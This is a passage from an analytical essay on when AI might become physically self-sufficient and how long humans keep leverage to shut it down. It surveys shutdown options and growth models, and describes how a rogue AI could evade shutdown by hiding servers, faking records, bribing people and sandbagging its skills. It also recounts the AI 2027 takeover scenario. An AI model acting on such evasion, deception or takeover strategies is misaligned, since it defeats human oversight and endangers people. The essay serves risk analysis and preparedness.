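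H also depends on what people withhold. If the engineers who make lithography machines went on strike, the public would hardly notice for months, but R would be very long too, because existing chips would keep working. If people instead cut the power to a data centre, R would be only the day or two that its generator fuel lasted, so the cut could work even if people could bear it for only a week. The power would have to stay on for nearby users such as hospitals.

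### Stopping two models and stopping everything

According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This is good evidence that a government can still make a leading AI company withdraw its best products at short notice. The public presumably lost little, because customers could use older models or those of competitors.

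It's much weaker evidence that people could stop an AI that was trying to avoid being stopped. Anthropic obeyed, the two models didn't resist, and nobody had to find out where they were running. The withdrawal also lasted only 19 days.

An AI that had copied itself to many places would be harder to shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run on many computers at once, so unplugging one wouldn't stop them. Companies are therefore experimenting with several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop individual agents and shut down the computers those agents need. Researchers don't yet know whether these defences would work on a system designed to evade them.

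Governments would also lose time working out what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. In a real attack, the AI could keep spreading while governments investigated.

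*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can burn out electronics. One warhead would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the public grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack on them.

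Shutting down the internet would be less violent but would also hurt people more than AI. One way would be to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States. If all 13 stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after a day. A capable AI could avoid the lookups by storing the numerical addresses, while hospitals, banks and factories lost their connections.

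Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables built or planned. Even complete disconnection would only contain the AI, Vermeer notes, and people would then have to remove it without the internet. He also considers software that would hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power, but nobody knows whether such software would work or stay under control.

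These are worst cases, and Vermeer chose them because they could work worldwide. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and he thinks targeted measures would probably be better wherever people know what to target. So whether a tolerable shutdown is feasible depends heavily on knowing where the AI is.

An AI could try to make a targeted shutdown difficult. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, explains in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* why he takes little comfort from our ability to unplug servers. AI systems might persuade, bribe or threaten people into renting servers and buildings for them, which would look like ordinary human property. They might also fake a company's records so that its computers seemed to be doing their normal work. Karnofsky makes the strong assumption that a huge number of AI systems would coordinate against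 us. But even a few hidden sites could make a targeted shutdown fail, leaving only the more destructive options.

People can do a lot about this beforehand. They could keep a register of large data centres, give somebody the legal power to disconnect them, and rehearse doing so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the ability to halt dangerous AI activity has to exist before anyone needs it, and Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion about planning. Small automatic stops that reset quickly, like the trading halts on stock exchanges, would cause much less disruption than anything on his list.

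### How people could come to need AI more

The more a society relies on AI, the more harm any shutdown would do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this growing reliance could permanently disempower humanity even if AI never rebels or makes a sudden leap in ability.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, though far from perfectly. People maintain this partly on purpose, by voting, boycotting companies and striking. But the researchers think a less visible cause matters more, which is that these systems can't function without human work. A cup of coffee reaches a customer because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer can pay because they earn money too. About 60% of America's national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

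If AI does the work instead, money mostly stops flowing to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need for its citizens' goodwill. Unions lose leverage as AI gives employers an alternative to workers. Even brutal governments in the past needed people, so they risked collapse if they neglected basic needs for too long. A government that ran on AI might not face that risk.

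People might notice all this and still fail to stop it. A company that kept careful human oversight would lose business to competitors that didn't. Voters could ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from AI could spend some of the money on lobbying and changing public opinion. People might also be getting richer for much of this time, through investments or government payments, so they would have little reason to fight for their shrinking share of economic decisions.

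Kulveit and colleagues describe one mechanism that would shorten the time people could hold out without AI. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they stop investing in the human skills for it, even before AI can do the work well. Suppose hospitals stop training people to read scans because they expect AI to do it better soon. Ten years later, switching off the AI would leave them with only a few ageing specialists. The AI might still depend on human electricians, but the hospitals would need the AI far more urgently.

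Critics have raised several objections to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls it one of the smarter arguments on the subject but asks when humans were ever in control. It's true that nobody steers the world economy, but the argument requires only that the economy couldn't produce much without people, and that this limited how much it could harm them.

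A more serious reply, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges. An AI takeover may become obvious only when it is too late to stop, but people losing influence over many years would learn what was going wrong and could use powerful AI to help fix it, unless that AI was badly misaligned. This is a good reason to expect better remedies later, but people must still be able to use them. In the invented example above, stopping work is easiest in year 0, when hardly anyone would see a reason to do it, and impossible by year 5, when the problem is plain.

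The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out politics. He says they contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people form movements, governments change course, and expecting a disaster alters how people behave. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise set off a major social conflict well before AI was capable of taking control.

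There is some evidence of this. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year in which 57% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. Opposition like this can slow the building of new data centres. It does much less to reduce reliance on existing AI, and most people who object to a data centre near their home can keep using AI every day. Jedlička is probably right that the slide wouldn't be smooth, but we can't tell from his argument which side would win.

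Even if most people wanted to act, they could fail because of poor coordination. If the United States cut the power to its AI data centres and other countries didn't, AI systems could keep running abroad, and their reserves might never run out. Each country would also worry that stopping alone would give its competitors an economic and military advantage. A threat that would work if every country carried it out may therefore be useless to any one of them.

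AI systems that argued well, and that people consulted about everything, could make people less willing to act by persuading them that a shutdown would be pointless or cruel. People might also lose track of what they were deciding. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", including in finance, politics and science. Officials would then have good reason to hesitate, because they couldn't tell when to order a shutdown or how much damage it would do.

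### Giving up control on purpose

People might also hand decisions to AI because they think it would decide better. The leading AI companies began to argue publicly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters of this view compare it with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. They argue that if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical.

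In past remarks that Mills also collected, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that AI should take over "life-critical" decisions once society has had time to adapt. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though they don't all welcome it.

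Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it. According to Castro, Amodei said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused competitors of talking about human control without changing what they were building. He also said that automation may have to slow or stop in some cases, such as when AI helps to build its successors without adequate human supervision. Anthropic has already automated part of that work, since Claude writes most of its code.

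The disagreement over what to do next may be smaller than the language suggests, because all of these companies sell AI that does more and more work by itself. The best argument for a handover also goes beyond self-driving cars. The critic who expected people to respond to gradual problems warns that it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI", since such an AI might handle complicated challenges better than we can and even increase our effective control over events. Losing the ability to overrule the AI might do people little harm if it really is aligned, but they will need that ability if it turns out not to be.

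Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible for deciding who has legitimate authority. It's less helpful for judging leverage, because people can become unable to do without AI one task at a time, without any law or vote giving it power. A city that lets driverless taxis replace human drivers can reverse the decision fairly easily while most of its residents can still drive. If a generation grows up without learning to drive, the city council will still have the legal power to ban the taxis, but a ban would leave most people unable to get to work.

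## Whether the chance to recover would fade slowly or end abruptly

People would have time to notice and correct a mistake if they lost their leverage over AI gradually and visibly, but they might not if they lost it within a few months. How AI becomes self-sufficient matters as well as when, because leverage can last for years and then disappear while very little else changes.

### Ten years or fifty

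At the start of 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She means that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. Lee told her that 20 years is the earliest he finds plausible. He puts the chance of self-sufficiency before then below 10%, his median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance it never happens.

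The debate between Cotra and Lee shows that most of their 40-year gap concerns how long the physical world would take to catch up with AI software. Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubted it would have enough bodies to use them. Cotra expects the physical world to catch up quickly because companies are already trying to automate both physical and software work, and because a much more intelligent AI would be better at unfamiliar jobs.

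The 10 to 20 years Lee allows for building a large robot fleet account for only part of his 50-year estimate. The rest presumably comes from waiting for a robot good enough to mass-produce, and from repairs, tacit knowledge and scattered odd jobs. Cotra asked whether, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year, we should extend the trend to the number of robots AI needs. Lee agreed for manufacturing and cost, which follow fairly predictable curves, but said extending the trend wouldn't show how often the robots break down.

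Cotra also counts a route to self-sufficiency that needs no robots, and finds it hard to give that route a very low probability. Lee thinks that route could take decades. So they would still disagree somewhat even if they agreed about robots.

### Why physical work would lag behind thinking

Forethought gives several reasons to expect AI to automate mental work before physical work. Mental tasks vary less than physical ones, at least in important areas such as AI research, and companies have far more records of how people do them. Mental work also happens entirely on computers, so AI doesn't have to handle physical problems such as a jammed door or a dropped part.

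Physical automation would also spread more slowly once it started. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, whereas a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build as many robots. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same.

Forethought divides the growth that would follow, which it calls the industrial explosion, into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots take over the physical work, including building more robots. A set of factories that make parts for each other would produce the new robots, rather than each robot copying itself. In the last stage, very small machines do the building, because small things are quicker to make than large ones.

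The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently. Forethought estimates that at the beginning of the second stage, with today's physical technology but plenty of AI to run it, robots would double in about a year. It gets there in two ways:

- American manufacturers produce about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment. If they put all of that value into new factories, their capacity would double in about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman management might make this two to four times faster.
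- A $100,000 robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as an average labourer, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories would stretch this to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers might then halve it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also puts the payback time at under six months. It adds that returns this high would attract outside money, so the number of robots could at first grow as fast as factories could build them.

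Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects one to five doublings before the doubling time halves. If it takes three, the first three doublings would take three years in total, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The world would have 8 times as many robots after three years and 512 times as many after five and a quarter. So even in a fast industrial explosion, people would have a few years at the start to see what was happening, but much less time to react later.

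### Binder's growth calculation

In August 2026, Binder estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government data. Every five years, the government asks businesses what they buy and from whom. The resulting input-output tables show how much each of 402 industries needs from all the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

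Binder then replaces the workers. Each industry buys robots and computing instead of labour, and the economy has to produce these too.

The last step uses a result by John von Neumann. If an economy reinvests everything it makes, there is a particular mix of industries that can keep growing together at the fastest possible rate. For an economy with a single industry, the rate is easy to work out:

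Growth rate = (output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) ÷ buildings and equipment

Suppose an industry with $100 million of buildings and equipment makes $200 million of goods a year. It uses $100 million of them as materials and $20 million to replace what wears out. That leaves $80 million for expansion, so the industry grows at a rate of 80% a year and doubles in about ten months. With hundreds of industries, a computer has to balance them all at once, because steel mills need machines and machine makers need steel.

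Binder finds that the American economy could double roughly every year if robots ran it with its 2017 production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, part of his longer analysis, gives more detailed results for 398 industries. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and factories run as they do today | 61% | 14 months |
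| Industries pay for robots and computing | 56% | 15 months |
| Factories run at emergency capacity | 79% | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder and construction takes time | 59% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out things.

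Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate. But in his longer analysis, with factories running as they do today, the same rise lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years. Growth would still be extremely fast, but people would have noticeably more time.

Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* traces this shift industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at its present level. In its analysis, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities take four to five years to double when construction delays and realistic saving are included, but the next doubling takes about half as long.

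*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that companies would choose different production methods if labour were almost free. For each ton of steel, a 1947 mill needed more workers than a modern one but much less machinery, so it would suit an economy with cheap robots better. Changes like this lower Binder's central estimate for the doubling time to between four and eight months.

### What critics dispute

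One reader of Binder's first instalment thought leading-edge chips could hold everything up, because chip production is very complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build extra capacity to make up for the delays. But he acknowledged that he hadn't looked into this in detail, and that his figures might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector. The chip objection seems the most serious of the technical ones, given how slowly chip capacity is currently growing.

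The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of earlier forecasts of this kind, argues that production has to end in somebody's consumption. If owners spent all their income on more machines, profits would collapse and they would be left with something like China's ghost cities. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary markets would reinvest everything, but it's less convincing if countries are racing to build weapons, since an arms race has no natural limit. Binder calculates that even an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

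The largest assumption is that robots can do every job. Jones and Tonetti instead base their simulations on the past 70 years of automation in the United States, which leads to more gradual change. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely one is. That seems fair, and Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

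Year zero in Binder's model is when robots can already do everything but hardly any exist, and this starting point matters a great deal for judging leverage. People keep their jobs for a while because robots are scarce, and Binder thinks even more people might move into factory work during the boom. Their leverage would depend on how many robots there were. His model has about 20 million robots by year four, several times the 5 million or so that might be enough to run the supply chain AI itself depends on. AI could therefore become self-sufficient two or three years after robots became good enough, before the whole economy had doubled once and while factories were hiring people.

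### A way around robots and chip factories

Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory work until they have made tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which could replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. In that case, fab engineers, miners and line crews would lose their leverage at about the same time, even if no robot could do their jobs. The last people AI needed might be a few laboratory workers and their suppliers, who might not know what they were helping to build.

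Lee replied that enough smart AI systems would probably work something out, but that this might require a different kind of technology and take decades. He had already suggested that even matching the human body might need something radically different from today's robots. He pointed out that aeroplanes are better than birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

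Bacteria prove that microscopic machines can copy themselves quickly, but not that anyone could design one that also builds computers. Forethought notes that bacteria may be too simple for anything like that. The disagreement is largely about how much experimental equipment is needed to develop such machines. Forethought expects some technologies to speed up only after an industrial explosion has provided enough equipment to test them. If tiny replicators are among them, they will come after the robot factories, and people will have had years of warning. They could come before the factories if one good laboratory is enough to develop them.

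AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overturn most calculations of what AI can't do. That could include Forethought's and Binder's numbers, which assume physical technology stays fixed. But the argument gives no date for any particular invention, and even a brilliant designer has to wait for cells to grow. There is currently no good way to put a number on this route, but it is the main reason a reasonable person could accept everything Lee says about robots and still worry about the next ten years.

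An AI could also prepare in secret by hiding its skills, which would be much easier than hiding a chip factory. If it deliberately did badly at repairs that were thought to require human technicians, those technicians would think they had leverage long after they had lost it.

### When machines learn the last task

Leverage could also end suddenly without secrecy or a new invention. In the bottleneck model described earlier, the people who do the last task can halt all production by stopping work, however few of them are left. The economist Charles Jones, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes how automation creates this situation: "Labor gets concentrated on fewer and fewer tasks, but those tasks are essential".

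Suppose 20 million people do 20 tasks, a million on each, and machines learn one task a year. The table compares two versions of this economy. In one, production needs every task. In the other, each task makes a separate product worth a twentieth of the total.

| Year | People still needed | Output lost in a strike if every task is indispensable | Output lost in a strike if tasks are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
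| 0 | 20 million | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 15 million | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 million | 100% | 50% |
| 15 | 5 million | 100% | 25% |
| 19 | 1 million | 100% | 5% |
| 20 | None | 0% | 0% |

The number of workers falls at the same steady pace in both versions. Leverage falls along with it when the tasks are separate, but when they are indispensable, leverage stays complete for 19 years and disappears in the 20th. In the second case, anyone who tracked only the number of workers would underestimate people's leverage for most of that time and have no warning that it would end so suddenly.

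Reserves would end the workers' leverage sooner. Suppose the owners have stored two years' worth of everything the remaining workers supply. From year 18 on, machines would learn the last tasks before the stores ran out, so the owners could wait out a strike. Two million people would still be doing indispensable work at that point, and nothing visible would mark the day their leverage ended. If the machines learn by watching the workers, a strike might delay them, but the delay would have to be longer than the workers could hold out.

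The drop would be less steep if machines could do the remaining tasks slowly before they could do them well. If they managed a fifth of the necessary speed in year 18 and half in year 19, a strike would cut output by 80% in year 18 and by 50% in year 19. Self-driving cars took about a decade to get from handling most situations to handling nearly all of them, which suggests a gradual decline. But if the last task depends on software, an update could improve every robot in the world in the same week.

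There might also be a task that machines never learn. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines an economy in which some essential physical work is extremely hard to automate. If even one such task is impossible to automate, people keep working however much computing power there is. If automating it is possible but takes a huge amount of computing power, people keep working only while computing power is limited. Lee's 10 or 20% chance of "never" fits the first case. However, nobody has identified an essential physical task that machines could never do, and an AI might redesign production to avoid needing it.

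Counting robots could be misleading too. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) describes a threshold that depends on how much of the production of humanoid robots comes from their own work. Far below it, the robots exist only because human-run industry keeps making them. Above it, their population can sustain itself, and either levels off or keeps growing. This is a useful way to think about independence only if "their own work" covers everything that production depends on. Robots might assemble 99% of new robots and still depend completely on the people who service the machines that print their chips.

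### Whether people could get their leverage back

A company that had automated half of a plant could go back to human workers fairly easily, because the people who used to do the work would still be around. Going back would get harder with time. Suppose 10,000 people know how to service a machine, with their ages spread evenly over a 40-year career. If nobody trains replacements, 7,500 will still be working after ten years and 5,000 after twenty. They would also lose skill without practice, so the real decline would probably be faster.

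Besides discouraging people from training, automation can take away the work they would learn on. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn by working for experts, and machines take over some of the work experts would otherwise give them. If this leaves each expert needing less than one beginner, some of the next generation can't find an expert to learn from. Ide shows that output then can't keep growing forever. The model is about growth rather than losing control of AI, but it suggests that automating only the easier part of a job can be enough to stop skills from being passed on.

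The plants might not suit people either. Binder's third instalment assumes that automated firms would get rid of offices, payroll systems and driver's cabs, which exist only for human workers. A mine full of trucks without seats or steering wheels would need new trucks before human drivers could return. People who wanted their jobs back might also have to persuade a government that no longer depended on them. Binder compares such governments to rulers who live off oil wells.

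Even if people recovered every skill and rebuilt every plant, they wouldn't automatically recover their leverage. By Emerson's definition, AI depends on people only if it has no good alternative. By then it would have robots, so it could use the retrained technicians but wouldn't need them. People would also be far behind in scale, because automated industry would have kept growing while they retrained. If it doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years.

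To make AI need them again, people would have to take the robots away or force AI to rely on some part that only people could supply. They could do that only if they still controlled something else, such as the power stations, the courts or the army. Preserving human skills is still worthwhile, because it would let people manage for longer with AI switched off.

### AI independence in plain sight

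AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI could become independent while people watched. Kokotajlo has a good record with this kind of forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who read his earlier predictions without checking the date might take them for a slightly garbled history of the four years after he wrote them.

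In the scenario, the American government considers in August 2027 what to do if an AI goes rogue. Officials and a fictional company called OpenBrain agree to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 has goals of its own, but it doesn't try to escape. As long as it seems loyal, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor.

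Lifland tells the rest of the story in a podcast episode, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Researchers notice warning signs, and one leaks them to the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only a few months behind. In the ending that the authors thought more likely, the committee decides to carry on. Robots start building more robots in 2028, and by 2030 AI systems in effect run everything, although people may still formally approve decisions. The AI systems wait until they are almost certain that they can survive alone, and then kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

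At the time of the vote, people still do all the physical work that keeps AI running. They have a plan for switching it off but choose not to use it because of the race with China. They lose their usable leverage soon afterwards, and the robots that make the loss permanent come later, with everyone's approval. The AI has to deceive people about its goals, but it can build its factories openly. So a long and visible build-up of robots doesn't guarantee that people will act, especially if the robots are making them rich. In the 2029 chapter, which BMann Consulting's *AI 2027* reproduces in part, people realise that they are obsolete.

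The *AI 2027* scenario depends on intelligence growing much faster than industry. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that sceptics expect two sets of obstacles, one to AI progress (such as a shortage of chips) and another to automation (such as the time it takes to build factories). If both are serious, AI and industry improve together over decades. *AI 2027* rejects the first set, because better AI researchers can get more out of the same chips. People would then have a few years in which they still run the physical world but face AI systems far more capable than they are. That would be better than nothing, but much less comfortable than the same few years with today's AI.

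The scenario's dates have changed several times. It has a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers, arriving in March 2027. When the scenario came out, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) already gave later medians of 2030 and 2028. A mistake in the forecast's code, found later, had made one estimate about nine months too early. A later update moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

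In their most recent comparison, Lifland and colleagues found that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. If the whole scenario slowed by the same proportion, its 2030 takeover would come between about 2031 and 2033. But the evidence so far covers only software, money and politics. It doesn't yet test the part about robots, where Lee would expect the scenario to fail. The scenario also takes only two years to go from the first robot boom to self-sufficiency, which is at the fast end of what Binder's figures allow.

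### What would make the loss slow or sudden

| Question | Answer that favours a slow loss | Answer that favours a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| Can machines do the remaining tasks badly? | Yes, and they gradually get better | No, until an advance makes them good enough |
| What kind of robots do firms buy? | Specialised ones, at different times in different industries | General-purpose ones that all use the same software |
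| Does AI improve much faster than industry? | No, chips and experiments hold it back | Yes, it becomes superhuman while people still run the factories |
| Could AI invent tiny replicators early? | No, it would need decades of experiments | Yes, a few laboratories would be enough |
| Do people know what AI can do? | Yes, because independent testers check | No, because AI or its owners hide it |

A slow loss isn't always safer than a sudden one. In the example with 20 tasks, people whose leverage declined steadily had lost half of it by year ten, while people with indispensable tasks still had all of theirs. Those facing the steady decline would have a better chance of noticing it, but they would have to act with less leverage. The others could wait much longer and still succeed if they acted before year 20.

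The evidence on robots gives some support to both a slow fade and an abrupt end. General-purpose AI models now control an ordinary robot arm better than specialist ones do, which makes it more likely that many physical jobs will be automated at around the same time. But robots break down, factories take years to build, and the industries behind AI differ widely. Without a surprising invention, building the robots and factories would probably take several years and be easy to see. During that time, people could still lose the ability to use their leverage within a few months, for instance if one country decided that it couldn't risk stopping.

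## Signs that the threshold is near

People could lose their leverage over AI while mines, fabs and power stations look much as they did the year before. Most of the measurements people would need to see the loss coming don't exist yet.

### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI production stack and record what people and machines do at each stage. In her debate with Lee, she suggested finding out how physically automated TSMC is now and how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". Repeating the exercise would show how fast AI's need for people is shrinking. If her ten-year forecast is right, machines should take over noticeably more of the work within the next few years.

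Nobody seems to have made such a map for physical work, but one for AI research is a good model. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company and rates how far AI had automated each. O\*NET is an American database of about 1,000 jobs that economists use to track automation, but its descriptions are too vague for such ratings. One task it lists for computer researchers is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's tasks are much narrower, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI split a task if AI seemed likely to take over two parts of it at very different times.

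The ratings run from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of it and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task while a person supervises and corrects it. At 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

The same method could work for a fab or a power station. Investigators would list the tasks, rate each one and count the people who do it. They would also need to find out how long the site could run if nobody did the task, and whether it requires an expert or anyone could do it under an AI's direction. The table uses invented figures for a fab with 1,000 workers.

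| Task | People | Rating | Fab can run without it for | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the wafer transport system | 20 | 5 | Indefinitely | Machines |
| Diagnosing faults | 300 | 4 | 1 week | Experts |
| Repairing lithography machines | 150 | 1 | 2 days | Experts |
| Replacing pumps and filters | 400 | 2 | 3 weeks | Anyone an AI can direct |
| Cleaning and deliveries | 130 | 3 | 2 months | Anyone an AI can direct |

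Only 20 people could leave this fab for good without affecting it. Another 530 do necessary work, but the owner could replace them with newcomers. The 450 experts hold most of the leverage, especially the 150 whose absence would stop the fab in two days.

An average rating would hide all this. If robots did 57 of 60 tasks alone, each rated 5, and the other three tasks rated 2, the average would be 4.85, yet the site would still stop without people. Two better measures are how many people do tasks rated below 5 and how many of them are hard to replace.

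Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that AI might make progress in ways a list of human tasks would miss. Some tasks on the list might become unnecessary. For example, human researchers write memos to explain their results to each other, but AI systems may not need to, and a fab without people could do without lighting and changing rooms.

### What robots can do so far

Epoch AI has also published ratings for robots in *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), which sorts tasks into five stages, from early research to commercial use. These are the ratings for industrial work in February 2026.

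| Task | Stage |
|---|---|
| Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility | Commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Serious limits even in the laboratory |
| Inserting small objects such as keys | Serious limits even in the laboratory |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research |

The cable task matters most for data centres. Robots had plugged rigid connectors into open ports with a 100% success rate, taking 27 seconds each, and the battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. But no robot had tried the whole job inside a cramped computer case. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing the exact job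 it had trained for.

Ratings like these go out of date quickly. The designer of a set of difficult household challenges told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had chosen tasks to push robots beyond cameras and simple grippers. He thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots did both using cameras alone, and he admitted that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible". The robots averaged only about 52% reliability across most of these challenges, according to Rivière and Denain. Still, anyone waiting for robots to develop a good sense of touch might miss the point at which they become useful without one.

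Results also depend heavily on the tools a robot's AI gets. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested language models on many kinds of robot. The overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, but even the best model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it moved a simulated arm step by step, and none could make a humanoid stand up from the floor. Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the camera image to identify an object and its distance.

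A few months later, in Apple's tests, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 96% of its attempts with a real arm. But Stanford's AI Index found that robots failed at roughly 88% of household tasks (Ticong 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). So robots' measured success rate in 2026 depended heavily on the test. Robocurve, a startup, hopes to build "the trusted measure of robot capability", which suggests that no such measure exists yet.

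Cotra would like to see graphs of the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids over time. Only the graph of humanoids exists, and it shows shipments doubling about every eight months in 2026. She also asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls with experience. If they couldn't, engineers would still be missing something basic.

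Lee cares more about cost and repairs. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would sell for under $20,000 by 2030. There is no good public figure for repairs. For humanoids, State of AI now watches measures such as how often people have to intervene, how much maintenance the robots need and whether customers order more after a pilot. Manufacturers and their customers presumably know these numbers, but manufacturers have much more to gain from publicizing sales.

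### Humanoids or any kind of automation

Lee told Cotra that humanoid robots are "a canary in the coal mine". He expects firms to pair specialised machines with people, so if robotics advanced rapidly with few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will keep an essential role. But if firms could put humanoids into more and more of their jobs, he could imagine automation reaching 100% after a decade or so.

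Cotra agrees that humanoids are special, but she would count any automation that takes over more of the stack as a sign. If neither specialised nor general robots were taking over more of it, she would conclude that progress was slower than she expected. She accepts that the last stage of automation might need humanoids or something more exotic.

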